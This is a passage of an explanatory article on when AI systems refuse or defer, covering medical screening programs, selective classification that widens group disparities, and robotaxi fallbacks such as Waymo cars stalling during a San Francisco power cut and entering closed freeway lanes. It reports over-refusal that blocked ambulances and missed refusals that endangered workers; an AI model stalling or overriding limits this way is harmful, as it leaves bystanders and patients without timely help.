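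Referred patients also do not always go. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes in the United States. One group had an automated eye exam during a clinic visit, and the other received a referral to an eye specialist and information about why it mattered. Within six months, everyone in the first group had had an eye exam, compared with 22 percent of the second. Even after an abnormal automated result, only 16 of 25 patients saw a specialist. A program that refers patients to a specialist when the photograph is blurred relies on the same kind of referral, although the trial did not study refusals. If most patients ignore these referrals, most refusals will lead to no examination.

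### Reporting only normal scans

A program can also refuse nearly everything by design. ChestLink, sold by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when it rates a scan as normal with very high confidence. It leaves all other scans to radiologists. ChestLink was the first such product to receive the European CE mark for autonomous reporting, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. British law still requires a human to sign each report.

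Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients in Danish hospitals, 1,100 of which were abnormal. It recognised 99.1 percent of the abnormal ones, while the radiologists' original reports had mentioned abnormalities in 72.3 percent of them. At that sensitivity, the program could clear only 120 of the 429 normal scans, or 28 percent. It would have cleared 130 patients in all, including 10 with an abnormality, one of them critical. Its coverage was therefore 8.5 percent and its selective risk 7.7 percent.

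The selective risk of 7.7 percent is high mostly because nearly three quarters of the scans were abnormal. Abnormal scans are much less common outside hospital wards. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of 522 chest X-rays from general practice and outpatient clinics at a British hospital trust, and 458 of them were normal. If ChestLink had the same sensitivity and specificity there, it would report on about 2,465 of every 10,000 scans and miss an abnormality in about 11 of those, a selective risk of 0.5 percent.

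Programs designed to assist radiologists are not suitable for this job at their ordinary settings. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tested ChestEye, another Oxipit program, on 1,470 patients, almost all of them outpatients. ChestEye reported no heart or lung findings for 1,089 patients. It was wrong about 93 of them, more than a third of the 263 patients who had such findings.

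*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* used a program from Lunit that scores a scan from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities, such as nodules and collapsed lungs, and defined the scan's normality as 100 minus its highest score. If a scan scores 3 for a nodule and less for everything else, its normality is 97. A high normality score therefore means only that the program detected none of the abnormalities it was trained to detect, which is the closed-world assumption again. The measure works as long as every abnormality raises at least one of the ten scores. A broken rib is not among the ten, so a scan that shows one could get a high normality score. A new lung disease might raise the score for a familiar one and so reach a radiologist, but this is not guaranteed.

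An X-ray correctly reported as normal can still mislead a doctor. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal. A program that receives only the image cannot recommend the scan, as a radiologist who reads the doctor's request could.

Mistakes become harder to find once radiologists stop looking at the cleared scans. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of these scans. In the example with 2,465 automatic reports, re-reading one in twenty would mean checking 123 scans and finding about half a mistake on average. A hospital handling 10,000 scans a year would find one mistake every two years, which is too few for it to notice if the error rate doubled.

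### Sharing the work with radiologists

Other systems answer when their score is high or low and refuse when it falls in between. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2019) describes an early example. A program decided whether the patient had pneumonia in the cases where it was confident, more than half of the test set, and a group of radiologists decided the rest together. The combination was more accurate than either the radiologists or the program alone.

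*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated the same idea on a much larger scale, using 1.2 million past screening exams from eight German sites. The program scores how suspicious each exam looks. It calls the exam normal if the score is below a lower threshold, calls it suspicious if the score is above an upper threshold, and otherwise leaves the decision to the radiologist. The table shows the results for two sites that contributed no training data.

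| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **Program alone** | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| **One radiologist** | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| **Program that refers uncertain exams** | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The program was worse than the radiologist across all exams, but better on those where it was confident. By refusing the rest, it improved on the radiologist in both respects while correctly clearing 63 percent of the exams. The simulation had to assume that radiologists would always accept the program's confident answers. It also included only cancers that screening had found, so it could not show whether the program would have caught cancers that radiologists missed. Vara, which makes the program, funded the work.

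Leibig and colleagues chose their thresholds for the best combined result. CoDoC, a system from Google, learns directly when to trust the program and when to trust the doctor. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) trained it on past cases that each included the diagnostic program's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. CoDoC calculates whether the program or the clinicians were right more often in each range of scores. For example, if the program is right 80 percent of the time at some score and the clinicians 70 percent, the program should answer, even though its confidence is not very high.

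On past cases from British breast screening, CoDoC cut false positives by 25 percent and clinicians' workload by 66 percent compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15 percent with three of the five commercial programs tested. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a newer system that takes a similar approach to staging liver scarring on CT. The model was better than radiologists at recognising early scarring but worse at recognising cirrhosis, and the combined system needed a radiologist for only 8 to 26 percent of patients.

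All these results come from past cases. The largest study of actual use is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where two radiologists normally read every exam. The program, also from Vara, tagged 56.7 percent of the exams as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5 percent, it prepared a warning that appeared only if the radiologist had judged the exam clear. It left the remaining 42 percent untagged.

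With the program, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called slightly fewer women back for further tests. The warning appeared in 2,233 exams and radiologists accepted it in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in exams the program had tagged as normal.

The comparison is weaker than that of the randomised Swedish trial, because the radiologists chose when to use Vara's software. Some used it to read the exams tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, so more of the women with cancer ended up in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically; before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. About 60% of the additional cancers were in situ, and some cancers of this kind would never have harmed the patient.

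Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and 15 percent fewer women would have been called back. But this detection rate includes only cancers that radiologists found at the time. Cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed will appear only in later years, and they matter most in deciding whether the program can work unsupervised.

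### Mostly ambiguity

The systems that share work with radiologists refuse ambiguous cases. The German program's two thresholds don't measure how unusual an image is, so an image unlike anything in the training data will go to a radiologist without a tag only if its score happens to fall between them. CoDoC has even less information because it never receives the image. If a familiar scan and a very strange one both score 0.02, it has to treat them the same way.

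Several things made this less dangerous in Germany. The program had learned from more than two million images, and it worked on machines from five manufacturers. Vara also monitored the program's predictions during the study, which could reveal that a new machine had changed the share of exams tagged as normal, though it would not catch an individual odd image. A radiologist still looked at every exam. If hospitals stop reading the exams tagged as normal, an unfamiliar image that gets a low score will have no fallback.

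A detector for unfamiliar images would be only a partial remedy, because even the best one in the comparison by Gutbrod and colleagues mostly detected changes in the look of an image. It might well miss a new disease in images from the usual scanner.

### What clinicians do with a refusal

The usual calculations assume that a radiologist reads a referred case as well as any other. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. Their volunteers decided whether an animal appeared in photographs that automatic wildlife cameras had taken and a program had refused to classify. Some volunteers learned that the program had refused, some saw the answer it would have given, some got both and some got neither.

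The volunteers did best when they knew that the program had refused but did not see its answer. A plausible explanation is that knowing about the refusal made them look more carefully, while seeing the answer biased them towards an unreliable guess, since the program refuses cases it is likely to get wrong. The volunteers were looking for animals and were not radiologists, so the effect may be smaller or different in experts. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt the common suggestion that a program should show its best guess along with a warning.

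German radiologists may have reacted to the tags too. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for exams tagged as normal and 30 seconds for untagged ones, though untagged exams were probably also harder. The faster readings might also have been less careful. In exams that the program rated normal, radiologists using it found 20 cancers among 154,891 women, or 0.13 per 1,000. Those not using it found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and the two groups of exams were not comparable. Radiologists using the program also called back a slightly larger share of these women, which would be unexpected if they had stopped paying attention. It remains unclear whether the tags make radiologists less careful, but anyone running such a program should keep monitoring these figures.

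In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Chunjong Park and colleagues (2021) added detectors for unfamiliar data to existing programs that diagnose skin cancer from photographs, lung disease from sounds and Parkinson's disease from movement. They converted the detectors' output into a score that ordinary users could understand and displayed it next to the diagnosis. People in the user study relied on results with a high score and disregarded those with a low one.

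So people do pay attention to such a score, which makes its quality more important. If a detector gives a high score to an image of a new disease from a familiar scanner, users will trust the wrong answer more than they would have without the score. They will also trust a correct answer less if the detector gives a low score to an unfamiliar image that the program can read well, as with the fetal ultrasounds from other hospitals.

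Refusals also change the radiologist's working day. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see few normal scans will lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that reading only difficult cases all day will tire them. The severity of these problems depends on how many scans the program removes. In the British example, where about 12 percent of scans are abnormal, removing 28 percent of the normal ones would raise the share of abnormal scans on the radiologist's list only to 16 percent. At the 67 percent specificity reached in some studies, the share would be about 30 percent. Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some normal scans back into the list, which would use up part of the time saved.

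### Whom the system refuses

The harm from refusal may fall mostly on certain patients. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2021) let a classifier refuse its least confident cases on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose, but the accuracy gaps between groups tended to widen, and for some groups the classifier's answers became less accurate as it refused more.

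One of the collections contained chest X-rays, in which the classifier had to find fluid around the lungs. Jones and colleagues had selected the images so that most patients with fluid had a visible medical device, such as a tube, and most patients without fluid did not. A classifier can take the device as a sign of fluid. It will then confidently call a patient with fluid but no device healthy, and that patient may not have been treated yet.

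The mathematics is fairly simple. Give each answer a margin *m*, which is large when the classifier is confident, positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. If the classifier answers only when its confidence is at least *τ*, its accuracy on those answers is

$$\frac{\Pr[m \ge \tau]}{\Pr[m \ge \tau] + \Pr[m \le -\tau]}$$

Suppose the margins in each of two groups of patients follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average margin is 1.5 for the majority and −0.25 for a minority that makes up 5 percent of patients. The table shows what happens when *τ* is 1.

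| | Accuracy without refusal | Accuracy with refusal | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority** | 93% | 99% | 30% |
| **Minority** | 40% | 32% | 67% |
| **All patients** | 91% | 97% | 32% |

The program now refuses two thirds of the minority and is wrong about most of the rest, but a hospital that looked only at the last row would be pleased with the results. Jones and colleagues proved that, for bell curves and similar shapes, refusal improves accuracy in groups where the classifier was already right more than half the time and worsens it in groups where the classifier was wrong more than half the time.

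This suggests fixing the classifier before adding refusal. Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to do as well as possible on the worst-performing group instead of on average. These classifiers had similar accuracy in all groups, and refusal then improved accuracy in every group. In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (2021), Joshua Lee and colleagues tried to train classifiers whose scores mean the same thing in every group.

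Both remedies require developers to know which groups matter and to have training data that identify them. Neither ensures that the system refuses all groups equally often, which may be impossible to do safely. Patients with cataracts, for example, have cloudy lenses that spoil photographs of the retina, and accepting these photographs would not help them. Whether unequal refusal harms anyone depends again on the fallback. The patients whom the program refuses most may get the best care if an experienced radiologist reads their scans the same afternoon, but they get worse service than everyone else if they have to travel to another town. The program's error rate does not measure this difference.

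### Limiting the task in advance

A company can avoid some of these problems by giving its program less to do. In October 2026 the US state of Utah began a one-year pilot in which a program from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A patient answers questions and scans their face with a phone. The program can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company leaves all other drugs to its clinicians. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot takes only adults with mild to moderate acne and that patients with severe or complex cases go to a doctor.

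These limits are legally binding under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which relaxes the usual rules only for the services in Nolla's proposal. Widening the task requires the written consent of all the parties. Fadul would like to include patients aged 13 and older and sees promise in other areas, such as urinary tract infections and influenza.

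*Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) describes how human review decreases in stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must approve each prescription before the patient gets it. For up to 500 patients in the next stage, a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors check 10 percent of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician. To advance a stage, the program must agree with doctors 95 percent of the time, cause no serious harm, and get state approval.

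A short list of treatments limits the damage from a wrong answer, because no photograph, however strange, can make the program prescribe a dangerous pill. This is an advantage over a detector, which has to recognise each unfamiliar case correctly. An earlier Utah pilot, in which a program from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, combines both methods. According to Medical Economics (2026), the pilot excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and several other groups in advance, and the program defers to a clinician when it detects something unusual or is uncertain.

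The list limits what the program can prescribe, but not who uses it. A user may have a rash that looks like acne, or a skin cancer among ordinary pimples. The acne cream will probably do little harm, but the patient may wait weeks before seeing a doctor about the real problem. To refer that patient at once, the program has to detect that the case is outside its domain, which the limits were supposed to make unnecessary. Nolla partly covers this by checking in weekly and referring patients who are not improving to a clinician. This works as a late refusal, based on the results of treatment instead of the photograph.

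Meeting the conditions for reducing review is also weak evidence that the program handles rare cases well. If 100 patients come to no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 percent by the rule of three, and with 500 patients it could still be 0.6 percent. If doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the program passes, even if the other five were for the only patients who did not have acne. The company says it tested the program on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps if they included other skin conditions. In the last stage, if the program mistakes a patient's rash for acne, there is a one in ten chance that a doctor will review the prescription, unless the patient complains or reports a side effect.

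## Refusal in autonomous driving

When a diagnostic program cannot identify a rash, the patient can usually wait a day for a doctor. A car at 70 miles an hour covers 31 metres in the next second, whether or not its software has recognised what lies ahead. The software cannot simply produce no output, because holding the same speed and direction is also an action. When it refuses to drive on as normal, it can slow down, request advice from a remote assistant, hand over to a human driver, or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state.

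Slowing is the mildest of these responses and takes effect at once. With firm braking, a car needs about 80 metres to stop from 70 miles an hour but only about 20 from 35. A car that slows when its software is unsure therefore has more time to identify what it is facing and needs less distance if it has to stop. But slowing sharply can surprise the driver behind, and the software must eventually either drive on or stop.

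### Handing over to a driver

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts automated driving into levels that differ mainly in who provides the fallback. At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road constantly and step in unprompted. At level 3, the human may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help within its declared domain. Robotaxis are meant to be level 4.

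People find it hard to watch the road constantly. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had a backup driver, who was looking at a phone, according to US accident investigators. Drivers of Level 3 cars don't have to watch constantly, but they need time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people resume control of a simulated car at 70 miles an hour when nothing was urgent. The median response time was about 4.6 seconds for people with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds, in which the car would have travelled 800 metres.

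*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, and longer if they were holding a phone or tablet. People react faster in an emergency. But taking the wheel doesn't immediately give a driver full control. In the simulator study *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

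A handover therefore suits situations where the software can foresee that it will have to refuse, such as the end of a motorway. A car at 70 miles an hour reaches an overturned lorry 100 metres ahead in 3.2 seconds, which is too little time for a handover. Even a level 3 car needs its own fallback for such cases, and a robotaxi always needs one because its passenger may be asleep or too young to drive.

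### Advice from a distance

Robotaxi companies employ people who can look through a car's cameras and respond to its requests for guidance. At Waymo, these assistants advise the car but do not steer it, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents could move a stopped car. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026).

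Giving a car advice is safer than steering it over a mobile network, since a half-second delay matters less, but the software still has to decide how far to follow the advice. US Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about this, and all said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car might instead reject everything an assistant suggests, making its request for help useless.

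For Smith, the level of automation also depends on what the car does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, he would call it level 4. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label, because the car depends on a human to get out of the way. He has long argued that the standard should set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition, since without them a company can describe almost any stop as a safe fallback.

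### Cars that should have held back

In early November 2026, two California Highway Patrol cars were weaving across the lanes of Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Police use this manoeuvre, called a rolling roadblock or traffic break, to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash. A driverless Waymo came up in the fast lane and tried to pass the cars. When one swerved, the Waymo tried to get around it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Nobody was hurt, according to *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026).

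This was a missed refusal, though it is unclear what the car had detected. It may not have recognised the police cars, or it may have recognised them and treated them as slow traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first rolling roadblock, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. A car that slowed and followed whenever the traffic ahead behaved very strangely would probably have done the right thing here, even without a detector for rolling roadblocks.

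Closed lanes were a more persistent problem. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, lists 13 cases of vehicles entering freeway construction zones that spring.

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave higher priority to avoiding other hazards. Better detection would not fix the second problem. Waymo stopped freeway driving and updated the software in June so that cars would recognise the zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down when they might be in one.

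Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars were nevertheless involved in eight more closed-lane incidents. The company sent out another update on 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a recall filing that describes three cars entering a coned-off lane a few days later. The dates are somewhat uncertain, because *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three cars entered a lane on 5 November. If this is the same event, it happened before the update and can't show whether the update worked.

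California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It also recalled 4,488 vehicles over incidents involving closed lanes, but reported no collisions or injuries from them. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

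By then, Waymo's engineers were thoroughly familiar with closed lanes. These lanes were inside the declared domain, but the software had apparently still not learned to handle them. One could therefore equally call the later incidents errors on familiar inputs, though the danger to construction workers in the closed lane is the same under either label.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". As in Tempe, the software produced a useful label but did not act safely on it. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Like the freeway pause, this narrows the operating domain until the company's cars can refuse properly.

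A car can also stop correctly and then set off too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses but moved again while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out. Waymo updated the software, but in November 2026 the agency began investigating whether the update had failed, since most of the known violations came after it. Another recall that month followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars to address this on 6 November. In both situations the reason for stopping still applied after the car moved, so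 a system that refuses to proceed also needs a rule for when to resume.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

The worst injury in these cases came from a fallback. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. As a fallback, it then pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

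In a recall report filed the next month, Cruise explained that its software had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, since a car stopped in a live lane may cause another crash. But a person was under the car, so the only safe response was to stay still. The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

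The car was right to end its normal trip, so this was not a missed refusal in the table of outcomes. The harm came from the next action, which relied on the same perception system that had just misread the scene. A fallback is most likely to begin when perception is unreliable, so it should depend on perception as little as possible. For instance, the software could have kept the car still because it had lost track of a pedestrian who had been in front of it.

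Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a crash. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits that October, partly because officials believed that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

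### Eight hundred cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Dark traffic lights are not unusual. Waymo's cars treat them as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the software sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant, and the car waited for a reply before crossing.

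For the first few hours this caused few problems. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual number, and the answers slowed. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Fortune (2025) describes videos of others stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told cars to park or return to their depots.

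In a filing with state regulators, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and the car later drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of them. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

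The delays reached people who had never ordered a robotaxi. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies three cases in which Waymos hindered the fire department:

- Firefighters who arrived at the burning substation had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews.
- A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- A Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, while a dispatcher waited on hold with the company.

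The city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Stalled Waymos blocked public transport in seven reported incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The city believes its records miss many cases, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

Most of the requests for confirmation were probably false refusals, and Waymo evidently thinks its cars can manage with fewer checks. The company can now mark an area as having a power cut, and its product director, Chinmay Jain, says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights.

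Waymo has also added an alarm that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise, because a single dark light is routine but a hundred in an hour mean a power cut. An earlier alarm might have led Waymo to suspend the service sooner. At a city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, the company said it had not stopped immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The suspension also took time to help, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking new passengers.

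### How a queue gets out of hand

An invented example shows how quickly remote assistance can fail. A city has 800 robotaxis and 20 remote assistants. On an ordinary day, each car requests help once per hour of driving and each check takes 30 seconds, so on average about seven cars are stopped at once. If the requests are independent, more than 20 cars will need help at once less than 0.001 percent of the time, so the company may think it has plenty of staff.

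A power cut breaks the assumption of independence, because all the cars meet dark lights at once. Suppose that each car now makes four requests per hour of driving. The fleet would make 3,200 requests an hour, but the assistants can handle only 2,400, so a queue forms. It does not grow forever, since a car that is waiting makes no new requests. Let *N* be the number of cars, *S* the number standing still, *r* the requests per car per hour of driving, *c* the number of assistants and *m* the checks each can finish in an hour. The queue stops growing when new requests match the assistants' capacity:

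$$r\,(N-S) = c\,m \quad\Rightarrow\quad S = N - \frac{c\,m}{r}$$

With these numbers, *S* is 800 − 2,400/4, or 200 cars. Each stop lasts about five minutes, ten times as long as usual. Suppose the stalled cars cause traffic jams, so the assistants face more confusing scenes and need a minute for each check. The number of stopped cars then rises to 500, and each stop lasts 25 minutes.

| | Requests per car per hour | Time per check | Assistants | Cars standing still | Length of a stop |
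|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary day** | 1 | 30 s | 20 | 7 | 30 s |
| **Power cut** | 4 | 30 s | 20 | 200 | 5 min |
| **Power cut with traffic jams** | 4 | 60 s | 20 | 500 | 25 min |
| **The same, with twice the staff** | 4 | 60 s | 40 | 200 | 5 min |
| **The same, with fewer requests** | 1 | 60 s | 20 | 13 | 1 min |

Doubling the staff still leaves 200 cars in the road, while cutting the requests to one an hour almost solves the problem. This favours Waymo's remedy, which is to tell the cars about the power cut. But that remedy works only for events the company has prepared for and recognises in time. After an earthquake, the cars might request help with cracked roads and fallen wires, and a message about traffic lights would not help with those.

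Real queues can be worse than the one in this example, which assumes that assistants take requests in turn and that each car drives off as soon as it gets an answer. Smith saw in images of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant may have to free one car before the next can move. He also suspects that many companies sort and assign requests badly when there are too many, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. If the mobile network fails, adding assistants will not help.

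### Is stopping the responsible default?

There is a good case for a car that stops when its software is unsure, because a stationary car has little energy to hurt anyone and a wrong guess at an intersection can kill. One passenger quoted in Fortune (2025) acknowledged that the stalled cars were unpleasant for other drivers but thought it "better safe than sorry". In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Phil Koopman notes that such cars often stop and request help when uncertain, and calls the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not handle so many requests at once.

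San Francisco's officials judge the same stops by their effect on ambulances. They had recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars blocking traffic even before Waymo's commercial service won approval in August 2023. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire. Power cuts are also foreseeable, and human drivers deal with dark traffic lights without calling for help. Hogan argues more broadly that driving is social behaviour as well as a set of rules. When the lights fail, people wave each other through, and a competent driver must be able to take part in that.

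The earlier rule for refusing, (*p* − *q*)*C* > *h*, helps to show where the two sides differ. Suppose that a remote check lowers the chance of a crash at an unlit traffic light by 1 in 2,000, and that a crash causes 10,000 units of harm. The check then prevents 5 units of harm on average. If a car blocking the road causes 2 units of harm a minute, a 30-second stop causes only 1 unit, but a five-minute stop causes 10 and a 25-minute stop causes 50. The same request at the same intersection is thus prudent on an ordinary day and harmful during the power cut. Because the car's own uncertainty is the same in both cases, software that considers only that uncertainty will get one of them wrong.

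Most of *h* also falls on people outside the car. A company that counts only crashes and its passengers' time will have its cars stop too readily, because it ignores the delay to the bus passengers and the patient waiting for the ambulance. California has since tried to shift some of this burden back to companies. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, they must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds.

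The cars at the dark lights were too cautious, while the ones in the closed freeway lanes were not cautious enough, so adjusting a single threshold for uncertainty would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Waymo wants its cars to cross dark intersections "more decisively". That seems justified where its records show that they cross safely, but it would be a bad general rule for cars that face a line of cones or a police officer who has stepped out of view. A better fallback would make false refusals less harmful. If a car can wait at the kerb instead of in the intersection, a false refusal delays its passenger but leaves the road open to an ambulance.

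## What standards require now, and what they would need to require

California's rule that robotaxi companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds is unusual because anyone can check it by timing a call. Standards and laws for machine learning systems contain few such numbers. Most prescribe a process that the maker must carry out and document, or state a principle, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A good process can make a system much safer, but an outsider who has only the finished product cannot use it to tell whether the product meets the standard or law.

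### Rules for vehicles

The international standard ISO 21448, from 2022, covers harm from systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera program that misses a pedestrian. It divides driving situations by whether the maker knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The maker must reduce the risk from known hazards, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this to AI, including the choice of training data and monitoring after release. UL 4600, a US standard, requires a safety case that includes what a vehicle does when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD). All three set out a process without setting a pass mark for driving.

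In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They come in two closely related versions with different legal effects. The forum adopted one version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on 24 June, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). Countries in the underlying agreement, including the United States, then start bringing some or all of such a text into their own law, or explain why they cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The other version, UN Regulation No. 185, is mainly for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Those countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The regulation takes effect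 unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot be in force before the end of January 2027.

The draft's central requirement was the principle that an automated car must drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, complained that this lacks objective measurement criteria and asked for tests based on particular scenarios. Consumer Reports (2026) made nearly the same complaint on behalf of car buyers, so the lack of a clear way to measure compliance is probably a real problem.

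The UN drafters deliberately left out strict tests. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers must describe the operational design domain (ODD), including roads, weather, lighting and other road users. Numerical criteria could still be added, since GlobalAutoRegs reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments.

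The EU's regulation for fully automated vehicles, as the European Commission adopted it in 2022, is more specific. For example, it covers a vehicle that cuts in ahead of an automated car. If the closing speed is *v*, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is at least

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

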